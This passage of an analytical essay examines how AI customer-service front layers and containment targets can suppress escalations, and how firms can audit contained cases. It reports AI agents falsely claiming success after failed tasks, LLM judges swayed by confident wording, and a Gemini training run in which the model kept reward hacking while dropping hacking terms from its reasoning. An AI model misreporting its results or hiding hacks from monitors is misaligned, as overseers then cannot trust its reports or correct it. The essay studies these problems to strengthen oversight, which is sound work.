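| Airline | 21.9% | 45% | 8.3 |
| Retail | 22.2% | 47% | 6.2 |
| Telecom | 10.9% | 3% | 8.6 |

The retail agents failed twice as often as the telecom agents, but an overseer who relied on the agents' own admissions would see only the last column and conclude that the retail agents were the most reliable and the telecom agents the least. In the telecom test, the simulated customer can also check whether the fix worked, which may discourage or expose false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one of the three domains has that feature. False claims also varied by model. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent, often after reasoning that the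 action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

These results are also relevant to vendors that use an AI evaluation to decide whether a case counts as resolved. Advani had five language models judge the customer-service runs. The 10 per cent that the best judge rated most suspicious included 13 per cent of the false successes, while a random 10 per cent would have included about 10 per cent. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success, and giving them the full task specification did not help. A vendor's evaluation may be better than this, particularly if it uses a newer model or checks the firm's records for the refund.

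Some silent failures have nothing to do with incentives. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports an audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools that AI agents can call. The audit found 91 failures in which a call appeared to succeed but some of the information or functionality was missing, and neither the agent nor the user was notified. An agent cannot escalate a problem it has no sign of, so dropping a containment target would not prevent these failures.

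An outside check helps with both kinds. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents doing software work overlooked the error in their own reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, yet solved 72 per cent of the tasks because failing tests exposed their mistakes. Agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check. Customer service is more like those tasks, since no test fails when a bot misstates the refund rules.

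### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The Guardian and Bloomberg reported that the bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised to the staff. The bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant.

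Both accounts of the call volumes can be true, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week off the staff while total demand grows by more than that. In that case, the bank's figure would be a fair estimate of what the bot did but a poor guide to how many people the bank needed. The rise could also include customers who rang again after the bot failed them, but the public statements do not separate repeat callers from new ones. The case is therefore good evidence that a firm can base a staffing decision on too narrow a measure, but only weak evidence of silent failures. The bank corrected the decision after staff and their union challenged it. Workers could see the queues because they still had jobs there, and could not have seen them a few months after leaving.

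In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and that customers got their answers in under 2 minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

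Klarna's case suggests that adding better measures than containment may not be enough. Its first announcement already included satisfaction and repeat contacts, and both looked fine. Those measures may have missed the problems Siemiatkowski later had in mind, or quality may have fallen after the first month. Klarna hasn't published figures that would settle this, and his remark is a judgement about quality rather than a measurement.

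Klarna also did not give up on automation. In late 2025 it said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents. The company's original figure of 700 described a workload, although Chum (2026) presents it as 700 dismissals in the headline of *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, an article on a Polish telecoms site. Chum's conclusion that Klarna still needed experts for complicated cases fits the threshold rule well.

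### Penalising the report instead of the fault

A containment target penalizes reporting a difficulty but does nothing to resolve it. Google accidentally created a similar incentive while training a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by leaving the shortcuts out of its reasoning.

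Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to "hacking", or gaming the task's scoring, became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

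If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the model by counting hacking terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run, whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the wording appeared at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording, but not that it caused the rise in hacking, since models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on. Google analysed only one small run that was not part of any production model, and the model's reasoning was not an escalation, because nobody had asked it to report anything. Still, as critics of containment targets fear, the penalty made reports rarer without reducing the faults.

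Workplace safety offers an older comparison, because many employers reward staff for low injury figures. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a scheme for drivers that gave each group 200 Swedish kronor per vehicle, or 6,000 for a typical group with 30 cars. Each accident reduced the total by 100 or 200 kronor, and after a year the group spent the rest on a party or a trip. Reporting a scratched bumper therefore left less money for the whole group, which gave drivers a reason to hide accidents as well as to avoid them.

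It is unclear how often such bonuses lead people to hide injuries. The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Workplace Safety and Health*, estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries. Experts and industry officials told the office that these schemes may discourage reporting, but it found only two studies that had tested this, and neither detected a link.

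*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20 and 91 per cent of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. In 12 of the studies, workers gave fear as a reason, including fear of losing their jobs or of seeming careless. Only one study, a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, tested bonuses statistically. Apprentices reported less where employers disciplined injured workers, but the review does not list bonuses among the barriers to reporting. In another study, some construction workers said they would rather collect the safety bonus than file a claim. The injury research therefore offers stronger evidence that punishment suppresses reports than that bonuses do. The situation of bank staff who lost 20 points for a transfer was closer to punishment.

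According to the same systematic review, injury claims fell after an insurance discount for farms was introduced, but claims for injuries that caused 30 or more days of disability did not. Under-reporting would produce this pattern, because a farmer can leave a sprained wrist off the record much more easily than a crushed leg. Farmers might also have become more careful about small hazards only. Either way, the total number of claims would have overstated how much safer the farms had become.

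### What overseers can infer from a fall

Suppose the example firm's escalations drop from 1,000 a month to 300. One explanation is improvement: the AI now handles 700 of the hard cases as reliably as routine ones, which leaves 97 uncaught errors a month. The other is suppression: the AI is no better and the front layer simply keeps those 700 cases, which leaves 370. Bayes' rule gives the odds of improvement against suppression after the fall:

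odds after = odds before × P(fall, given improvement) / P(fall, given suppression)

The fall is certain under both explanations as described, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A manager who thought improvement three times as likely as suppression before the fall should think the same afterwards. Looking at the cases that still arrive doesn't help if they are the same kind of hard case under both explanations.

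The fall does rule out a third possibility, that nothing has changed. Say the manager starts by giving a probability of 50 per cent to no change, 30 per cent to improvement and 20 per cent to suppression. After the fall, these become 0, 60 and 40 per cent. The manager is right to be more confident that the AI has improved, but the probability of suppression has doubled too.

Even the assumption that both explanations predict the fall equally well can favour the firm too much. If the front layer suppresses escalations to meet a 97 per cent target, about 300 cases will reach people. If the AI has improved, the number could be 100, 450 or 800, and would be near 300 only by luck, unless management chose the target with that upgrade in mind. A count that exactly matches the target is therefore some evidence of suppression.

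American injury statistics raise the same question on a national scale. Gelman (2026), in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, notes that private employers recorded 2.4 million injuries and illnesses in 2025, the fewest since the series began in 2003, and asks whether the people and systems that produce the count still see what happens at work. Recorded illnesses fell by 26.1 per cent, mostly because there were fewer respiratory cases as Covid-19 receded. Injuries fell by only 1.5 per cent, which could reflect safer workplaces or fewer reports. Breaking a count down by type can therefore narrow the question, even if it doesn't answer it.

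A target also weakens the count as an alarm. Suppose a serious fault, such as a broken link to the refund system, strikes in one month out of ten. Without a target, escalations exceed 1,300 in 90 per cent of the months with a fault and in 5 per cent of the others. A manager who sees more than 1,300 escalations can then work out the probability of a fault:

P(fault) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

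In a month with fewer escalations, the same calculation gives about 1 per cent, so a quiet month is reassuring. If the front layer instead holds escalations at 300 every month, the count is the same with or without a fault. The probability of a fault then stays at 10 per cent, and the count gives the manager neither warning nor reassurance. The content of the 300 cases may still offer a clue, for instance if refund problems suddenly make up most of them, though not if the front layer happens to keep those cases.

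One practical response is to investigate unusually low counts. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, found far more workers in pain than the 445 on the company clinic's records. It recommends investigating departments with too few reports as well as those with too many.

### Staff, skills and complaints

The damage grows once a firm bases its staffing on the low count. If each reviewer at the example firm can handle 100 cases a month, 1,000 escalations need ten reviewers and 300 need three. If management keeps three, then discovers the errors and drops the target, escalations return to 1,000 a month and the reviewers can handle only 300 of them in normal hours.

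Overtime or agency staff might double the cost of a review from $8 to $16. The escalation threshold then falls from 0.8 to 1 - 16/40 = 0.6, which is the AI's chance of getting a hard case right. At that price the firm gains nothing by escalating hard cases, and at any higher price it does better to leave them to the AI. The staff cuts have made suppressing escalations look correct, but it would be a mistake to base a long-term decision on the emergency price, because the firm could hire and train reviewers until a review cost $8 again. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that some employers are reversing their cuts and finding human judgement still critical in many roles.

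New reviewers may take a while to become as good as the old ones. In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation takes away the practice operators need while leaving them responsible when it fails. These are often the hardest moments, so an operator who steps in needs more skill than before and has had less chance to maintain it. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills from years of doing the job by hand, which their successors won't have.

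Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The doctors also kept examining patients throughout, so reviewers who rarely see a case might lose more skill, or lose it differently.

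A containment target causes only part of this loss. The example firm's best policy already takes away the 9,000 routine cases on which new staff would normally learn, and the target then removes 70 per cent of the hard ones. A moderate loss of skill would not change the firm's decision by itself. If reviewers were right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold would be 0.9 - 8/40 = 0.7, and people should still get the hard cases. But if each review also cost $12, the threshold would fall to 0.6 again.

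Overseers outside the firm can lose information too. In *Chatbots in consumer finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2023) warned that bank chatbots may fail to recognise that a customer is disputing a transaction, and that some customers get stuck in loops without reaching a person. US law gives customers specific rights when they dispute a charge, and they don't need to use legal language to invoke them. If someone writes "I never bought this" and the bot replies with a list of recent purchases, the bank may have to investigate a dispute that nobody there knows about. The dispute won't appear in the figures that managers review or in the dispute log that an examiner requests.

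Customers can complain directly to a regulator, and the bureau drew on such complaints for its report. These complaints come only from customers who know the regulator exists and have the patience to write to it, so they have much the same bias as escalations that customers have to insist on.

### When fewer escalations are good news

A better system also produces fewer exceptions, so treating any fall in the count as suspicious would punish success. When an upgrade cut the example firm's error rate on hard cases to 15 per cent, the cheapest policy was to escalate nothing. Bayes' rule gives no general reason to favour suppression over improvement as the explanation, so overseers need evidence other than the count.

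The technology chief of Lunar, a Nordic online bank, says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that 80 per cent of customer sessions end without escalation and that 70 per cent of those get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. If ratings that good are twice as likely when the AI is resolving more problems as when it is suppressing escalations, they shift even odds to two to one in favour of real improvement. The ratings are not much stronger evidence than that, because a customer who got a polite wrong answer may still give a top rating, and one who gave up may not fill in the survey.

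Better evidence comes from events that are recorded regardless of what the front layer does, like the farmers' serious injuries. For a bank, these include formal complaints and payments that customers reverse through their card company. If such events fall along with escalations, improvement is the more likely explanation. If they stay level or rise while escalations fall, the front layer is probably suppressing cases.

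These events, however, are rare. Suppose one uncaught error in 100 at the example firm leads to a formal complaint. Suppression would then produce an average of 3.7 complaints a month, and improvement about 1. If complaints arrive at random, the probability of exactly two in a month is 17 per cent under suppression and 18 per cent under improvement, so such a month barely helps the firm tell which is happening. Over a year the expected totals are 44 and 12, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce. But by then the firm may have let seven of its ten reviewers go.

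## Auditing cases that were never escalated

The example firm would need about a year of formal complaints to tell an improved AI from one that suppresses escalations. It can tell within a month by using an audited sample, meaning contained cases that it selects at random, or by another rule with known probabilities, and that people then judge. The sample gives the firm the error rate among contained cases, the one figure it can't get from escalations.

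### Drawing and judging the sample

An audit has four steps:

1. A program that the front layer cannot read or influence draws closed cases from the log and records the probability it used for each.
2. A reviewer sees the customer's request and the firm's records, but not the front layer's decision or its confidence, and decides what should have happened.
3. A second person compares this decision with what the front layer did, and marks any difference that matters as an error.
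4. An analyst scales the errors up to all contained cases.

For the last step, each error counts as one divided by the probability of drawing that case:

estimated errors = sum of 1 / (probability of drawing the case), over all errors found

If the program drew one case in 50 and reviewers found two errors, the estimate is 100.

If the front layer could detect which cases people would check, it might escalate those or handle them more carefully, making the estimate too low. Drawing cases only after they close prevents this. Reviewers don't see the bot's answer, because a fluent one can persuade them too. In a chat, the bot's replies have to be hidden, which is awkward when the customer's later messages refer to them. Reviewers also have to work out the answer from scratch, so checking a case takes about as much work as handling it.

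### What 300 checks can settle

Under the 97 per cent target, the front layer gets 370 of its 9,700 contained cases wrong, or 3.8 per cent. If reviewers never make mistakes, a random sample of 300 should contain about 11 errors. If the AI had improved instead, 97 contained cases would be wrong, and the sample should contain about 3. Finding 11 therefore favours suppression by a wide margin:

P(11 errors, given suppression) / P(11 errors, given improvement) = (0.0381/0.01)^11 × (0.9619/0.99)^289 ≈ 600

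A manager who had thought improvement three times as likely as suppression should now think suppression 200 times as likely.

The sample gives a less precise estimate of how many errors there are. Eleven errors in 300 cases is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of 1.8 to 6.5 per cent, or roughly 180 to 630 wrong cases a month. The audit still narrows the range for the overall error rate to about 3.0 to 7.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 to 98.2 per cent from the escalated cases alone.

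At $8 a check, the audit costs $2,400. The containment target costs the firm $5,600 a month more than the best policy, so the audit pays for itself in about two weeks if the results lead management to drop the target. Catching errors would not justify the expense on its own, because the 11 errors cost $40 each and the firm would save only $440 even if it could undo them all.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more checks. Front layers A and B escalated the same cases but made 370 and 520 errors among the cases they kept. Samples of 300 kept cases would show about 11 and 16 errors, and chance often produces a gap that size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the firm would need to check about 2,900 cases from each system.

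### Rare faults and stratified samples

Even if 300 checks find no errors, the caseload may still contain some. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n cases is (1 - p)^n. Setting that to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 checks. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the firm would need about 30,000 checks, or three months of its caseload. It can tolerate such a fault if each error costs $40, but not if an agent might send $5 million to the wrong account.

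Stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. The firm sorts contained cases into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose it checks 200 of the 9,000 routine cases and 100 of the 700 hard ones, and finds 2 and 40 errors. Each routine check represents 45 cases and each hard check represents 7, so the estimated total is 2 × 45 + 40 × 7 = 370 errors, or about 4 per cent of contained cases. Without the weights, 42 errors in 300 checks would give an error rate of 14 per cent. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 650 checks drawn at random from all contained cases.

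The gain can be much larger if the log identifies the only cases on which A and B differ, which are hard cases whose customers don't insist on a person. About 40 checks per system can then replace the 2,900. The firm can even group cases by the front layer's own labels. If the front layer labels hard cases as routine, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, provided that every group has some chance of a check.

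A firm can also weight its sample by risk, checking more of the cases where errors are likely or expensive. Suppose the fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases affects only refund disputes, which are 1 per cent of the caseload. It then occurs in one dispute in 100, and checking 300 disputes would probably find it. But somebody must first suspect refund disputes, and a fault elsewhere becomes harder to find because the extra checks on disputes leave fewer for other cases.

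### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers who must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit often use software to decide which ones to read. They can then read a random sample of the rest to check for relevant ones they missed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant, and describes the profession's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

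A search can miss most of the relevant documents and still have low elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. If 100,000 documents were discarded and estimated elusion is 1 per cent, the search missed about 1,000 relevant documents. If the lawyers found 4,000 relevant documents elsewhere, their recall, the share of all relevant documents they found, is 80 per cent. If they found only 500, it is 33 per cent, with a range of 25 to 44 per cent if the elusion estimate came from a sample of 2,399. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to the way vendors quote margins of error for this reason, arguing that a sample of 385 or even 2,400 "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

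A firm that audits contained cases can make the same mistake. An error rate of 3.8 per cent may sound tolerable, even though the example firm's front layer escalates only about a quarter of the cases it would get wrong. The firm should calculate both figures.

Researchers have begun to use elusion tests on AI. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review on checking software with language models, used a model to screen out irrelevant records, then rechecked 207 of the model's exclusions and found one mistake. That rate of 0.48 per cent, with an upper limit of 2.66 per cent, implies about nine missed records among the 1,860 exclusions nobody rechecked, though the number could be anywhere from 0 to 50. The review estimated that about four of the nine would have qualified for inclusion. In the worst case, those four would have turned one narrow majority, 42 of 83 studies, into a minority.

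### Rescreening cervical smears

American laboratories have decades of experience with compulsory audits of this kind. In a Pap test, a technician examines cervical cells under a microscope and passes abnormal slides to a senior colleague, usually a pathologist. A slide the technician calls negative normally gets no further review, so a missed cancer goes unnoticed.

Press coverage of poor laboratories in the 1980s helped to bring about the federal law behind the rules, passed in 1988, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), a report by the CDC, the US public health agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reported that year that one Californian laboratory, which already rechecked a tenth of its normal slides, had found that technicians misread 5 to 6 per cent of them. In 1989 the authorities shut down another, Central Pathology Services, which had been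 processing about 2,600 tests a day. State officials said it had misdiagnosed 21 per cent of a random selection of tests (Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Warning to Go to Other States*).

Under 42 CFR 493.1274, a qualified person must review at least 10 per cent of the cases that technicians read as negative. The laboratory must choose cases at random, include some from patients at higher risk, and finish the review before it reports the results. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade lesion, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. Technicians may examine no more than 100 slides a day, and the regulation guards against Goodhart's law by forbidding laboratories to use that limit as a performance target.

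Reviewing a random 10 per cent of smears catches few errors. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, tested this method against two alternatives on 6,135 smears from a community clinic.

| Method | Missed abnormal smears found | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of 10% of negative smears | 7 | 1 unit |
| Review of negative smears from higher-risk patients | 32 | 2 units |
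| Quick look at every smear before routine screening | 132 | 2 units |

The quick look raised the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory detected from 71.3 to 92.2 per cent. Random review did poorly, as expected, because a random tenth of the slides contains only about a tenth of the errors. It is more useful for measuring a laboratory's false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides it calls negative. According to the CDC report, only random rescreening can measure this rate, because slides chosen for their risk contain more errors than usual.

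But random selection doesn't help if reviewers miss the errors in the cases they check. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, estimated how often this happens from a clinical trial with 25,124 slides. Manual rescreening missed 73 per cent of the errors, more than three times the miss rate of the original screening. They concluded that laboratories cannot use manual rescreening to calculate their false-negative rates.

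### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

If the example firm's reviewers also missed 73 per cent of errors, they would find about 3 in a sample of 300 instead of 11. The manager expects to see about that many if the AI has improved, so a bad audit would make suppressed escalations look like an improvement.

This seems to have happened in American laboratories. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) notes that most report detecting well over 95 per cent of abnormal slides, based on rescreening, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80 per cent. Rescreeners see only slides that a colleague has already called negative, so there are no known abnormal slides to test them on. Knowing this may also make them less alert.

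A quick look before routine screening solves this, because the abnormal slides that routine screening later finds can be used to test the first reviewer. If that reviewer spotted 60 per cent of them, the laboratory can assume a similar rate for the slides that routine screening missed, and divide its count of those by 0.6. Other laboratories plant errors. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, mentions at least two that mixed known abnormal slides into the ones for review. The example firm could add 20 cases with known errors to its sample. If reviewers caught 15 of those and found 9 errors among the real cases, the true number would be about 12. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange for errors nobody has thought of.

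Reviewers can also see errors where there are none. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit of 374 negative slides from women who developed cervical cancer within 42 months. Three pathologists, each with more than 30 years of experience, examined them blind among 866 other slides. At least two of the three called 54.6 per cent of the cancer patients' slides abnormal, but they said the same of 23.9 per cent of the other slides that laboratories had reported as normal. Some of those may have been real misses. All three experts agreed on only 40.4 per cent of the cancer patients' slides, even when the only choices were normal, abnormal or unreadable.

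False alarms do a lot of damage when true errors are rare. If reviewers catch a share r of real errors and wrongly flag a share f of correct cases, then at a true error rate e:

share flagged = r × e + f × (1 - e)

With r at 75 per cent and f at only 2 per cent, reviewers at the example firm would flag about 14 cases in 300 under suppression and 8 under improvement. Finding 14 then favours suppression by only about 6 to 1, compared with 600 to 1 for perfect reviewers. Correcting this takes little work, because a second reviewer needs to check only the 14 flagged cases. If that removes all the false alarms, about 9 errors remain, and the odds rise to more than 300 to 1.

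### Missing records and auditors with an interest

Some errors leave no trace in the record. The CDC report distinguishes slides that a technician misread from slides that never contained the abnormal cells because the doctor's sample missed them. Rescreening cannot catch the second kind. A chat log can also lack the evidence a reviewer needs, for example when the customer's proof of purchase is in an email or a tool returned only part of her order history. Even when the record is complete, the second reader may be wrong. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* calls the quick review of slides "an unverified reference test", since nobody confirms the result with a tissue sample. The smear rules partly address this by requiring laboratories to compare reports of serious abnormalities with any available biopsies. A firm could phone a few randomly chosen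 customers from its sample and ask what happened next.

Whole records can be missing as well. The Polish auditors identified 613 negative slides that preceded a cancer, but laboratories handed over only 431. Some laboratories had already destroyed their slides, as the law allowed, and one refused because it doubted the legal basis of the request. The safest way to handle missing records is to report the best and worst cases. If 15 of the example firm's 300 transcripts are missing and reviewers find 11 errors in the rest, the true number in the sample is between 11 and 26.

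That laboratory's refusal also illustrates why the organisation under audit should not control the evidence. American laboratories use their own staff for the 10 per cent review, so the government hires an independent contractor to rescreen a random selection of at least 100 specimens per laboratory. The contractor has no say over penalties. According to the CDC report, 108 of the 263 laboratories surveyed between fiscal years 1989 and 1996 (41 per cent) had formal deficiencies. That share probably overstates the problem across the industry because complaints prompted some of the surveys. In a firm, the equivalent is an audit team that reports to whoever bears the losses from errors, not to the manager with the containment target or to a vendor that earns a fee per resolution.

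### AI judges as auditors

An AI judge could read all 9,700 contained cases for a fraction of what people would charge to check 300. Machines have sometimes been better auditors than people. In the 2001 trial, an automated system missed 34 per cent of the errors on rescreening, less than half the human rate. More recently, a laboratory in Puerto Rico began using AI to recheck every slide. *Implementing 100% quality control in a cervical cytology workflow* (Rivera Rolon, Gustafson and colleagues) reports that a pathologist working with the system's selections detected 82 per cent of abnormal slides and cleared 99 per cent of normal ones. Both systems do one narrow task that researchers could test against known answers.

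General-purpose judges have a weaker record. Those Advani tested were little better than chance at identifying false claims of success, and JEV and GPT-6 made nearly all the same mistakes on the items where JEV was certain. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the front layer will approve its errors. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) used an AI verifier's scores to decide which answers to questions about financial reports to release. Rules that released an answer after consistently high scores either exceeded the 5 per cent error limit or automated no more than 1.3 per cent of the tasks.

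A firm should therefore test its judge on correct cases as well as wrong ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a suitable measure. It takes the share of faulty answers a judge catches and subtracts the share of matched correct answers the judge flags, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

The better use of an AI judge is to help decide which cases people check. At the example firm, a judge as accurate as the one in Puerto Rico would flag about 397 contained cases, of which 303 would be real errors, and pass the other 9,303, of which 67 would be wrong. If people check 100 of the flagged cases and 200 of the rest, and the analyst weights each group by its size, the estimate is as precise as one based on more than 900 randomly chosen cases. A worse judge would make the estimate less precise but not biased, because people still check a random share of the cases it passed.

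### Statistical guarantees for agents that ask for help

Several groups in 2026 used human checks to set limits on an agent's errors instead of just estimating them. Cho and Sun study a system in which one AI drafts an answer and another scores it. The system releases a draft if it reaches a required score within a set number of attempts. Otherwise, an expert takes the task. Before launch, experts judge a sample of drafts that passed. For each combination of required score and maximum attempts, the method tests whether the error rate among released answers is below the firm's tolerance, then picks the approved combination that automates the most. Because it tests many combinations, it requires stronger evidence for each one, to keep the chance of approving any with too high an error rate below a chosen limit.

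In their test on financial reports, the share of tasks automated rose from 2.5 to 24.2 per cent as expert judgements accumulated, while about 1.2 per cent of released answers were wrong. The number of judgements a firm needs depends on how far its system's error rate is below the limit. With a tolerance of 5 per cent and a single rule to test, about 120 judgements would probably be enough to approve a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The example firm's system, which is wrong 3.8 per cent of the time, would need about 1,900.

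The guarantee assumes that both AI models stay the same and that new tasks resemble the pilot ones. If a manager later lowers the passing score to meet a containment target, the guarantee no longer applies. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that keep learning from the cases people handle. The method reweights past reviews to allow for how the system selected them. On four datasets, it needed 25 to 81 per cent fewer human judgements than the alternatives. But it covers only yes-or-no decisions and assumes the human is always right, which the smear studies give good reason to doubt.

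*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds a permanent audit into the agent's work. A separate program estimates the likelihood that help would improve each answer. Above a threshold, the agent always gets help. Below it, the agent still gets help with a small fixed probability, such as 5 per cent, and the program uses these random cases to estimate how often the agent goes without help it should have had. If that happens too often, the program lowers the threshold. In all 12 combinations of task and model, one version of the method asked for help less often than the models did when they decided for themselves, with the same rate of missed help. The models were small or fairly old, and the help came from datasets and a stronger AI instead of real staff.

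The guarantee makes no assumptions about the cases, but it takes a long time to become useful. Its main margin of error is the square root of 8 × ln(4/δ) / (μ × N), where μ is the probability of random help, N is the number of cases in which help would have mattered, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With μ and δ both at 5 per cent, the margin is still 26 percentage points after 10,000 such cases. The example firm has 490 a month, so it would take 20 months to reach 10,000.

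These guarantees also limit different things. *CRC-Router* (2026), a system for medical findings, limits the probability that the AI accepts a finding and is wrong about it. Cho and Sun limit the share of released answers that are wrong, and Kiyani and colleagues limit the share of cases needing help in which the agent doesn't get it. The table applies each measure to the example firm.

| What the guarantee limits | 90% containment (best policy) | 97% containment target |
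|---|---|---|
| Contained errors as a share of all cases (*CRC-Router*) | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Contained errors as a share of contained cases (Cho and Sun) | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Contained errors as a share of all the AI's would-be errors (Kiyani and colleagues) | 18% | 76% |

A 5 per cent limit on either of the first two measures would allow the containment target, even though the target suppresses 700 escalations a month. A 20 per cent limit on the third measure would rule out the target and still allow the best policy.

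## Escalation quotas and the cost of escalating too much

An escalation quota requires the front layer to send a minimum share or number of cases to people. A firm can use an audit to find out how many errors are in the cases the front layer keeps, but an audit doesn't make it escalate more. Under a quota, the front layer still chooses which cases to send, so the firm can't use them to estimate the error rate among the rest, as it could with a random sample. A quota also differs from a must-escalate list, which names kinds of cases that a person must always see, such as large refunds or data deletions.

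### Keeping reviewers in work and in practice

The best argument for a quota is that it keeps enough reviewers on staff. The example firm needs only three reviewers under its 97 per cent containment target, but ten under its best policy. A quota of 10 per cent guarantees 1,000 cases a month, enough work for all ten. If the firm later discovers that the AI was keeping hard cases, those reviewers can take them over immediately for $8 each, without overtime. The quota also removes any gain from pushing containment above 90 per cent, since no manager or vendor can score higher without breaking the rule.

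This protection costs money once the AI improves. After the upgrade that cut errors on hard cases to 15 per cent, the firm's cheapest policy was to escalate nothing, at $9,600 a month. With the quota, it would send the 1,000 hard cases to people and pay $11,600. The extra $2,000 a month may be worth paying if the firm doubts the upgrade or would need months to hire new reviewers.

It is less clear how much skill a quota preserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study of bowel examinations, where detection fell by 6 percentage points. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5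 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

The doctors in both studies kept examining patients. At the example firm, the three reviewers who stay would also keep handling 100 cases a month each. The seven who leave would lose that practice, so a quota protects skills mainly by keeping people employed.

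### Filling a quota with easy cases

Suppose the firm replaces its containment target with a 10 per cent escalation quota. The front layer already escalates 300 hard cases and must escalate 700 more to meet the quota, so the outcome depends on which additional cases it picks.

| What fills the other 700 places | Uncaught errors | Labour | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (97% containment target, no quota) | 370 | $2,400 | $14,800 | $17,200 |
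| Routine cases | 363 | $8,000 | $14,520 | $22,520 |
| Contained cases chosen at random | 343 | $8,000 | $13,720 | $21,720 |
| Hard cases | 90 | $8,000 | $3,600 | $11,600 |

If the front layer picks routine cases, the firm spends $5,600 to catch seven errors worth $280. Escalating nothing would cost less overall, at $19,600. Yet a regulator who checked only the escalation rate would see full compliance in each of the last three rows. This is another example of Goodhart's law. The escalation rate is some indication of oversight while the front layer sends people the cases it finds difficult, but a much weaker one once the front layer has a quota to meet.

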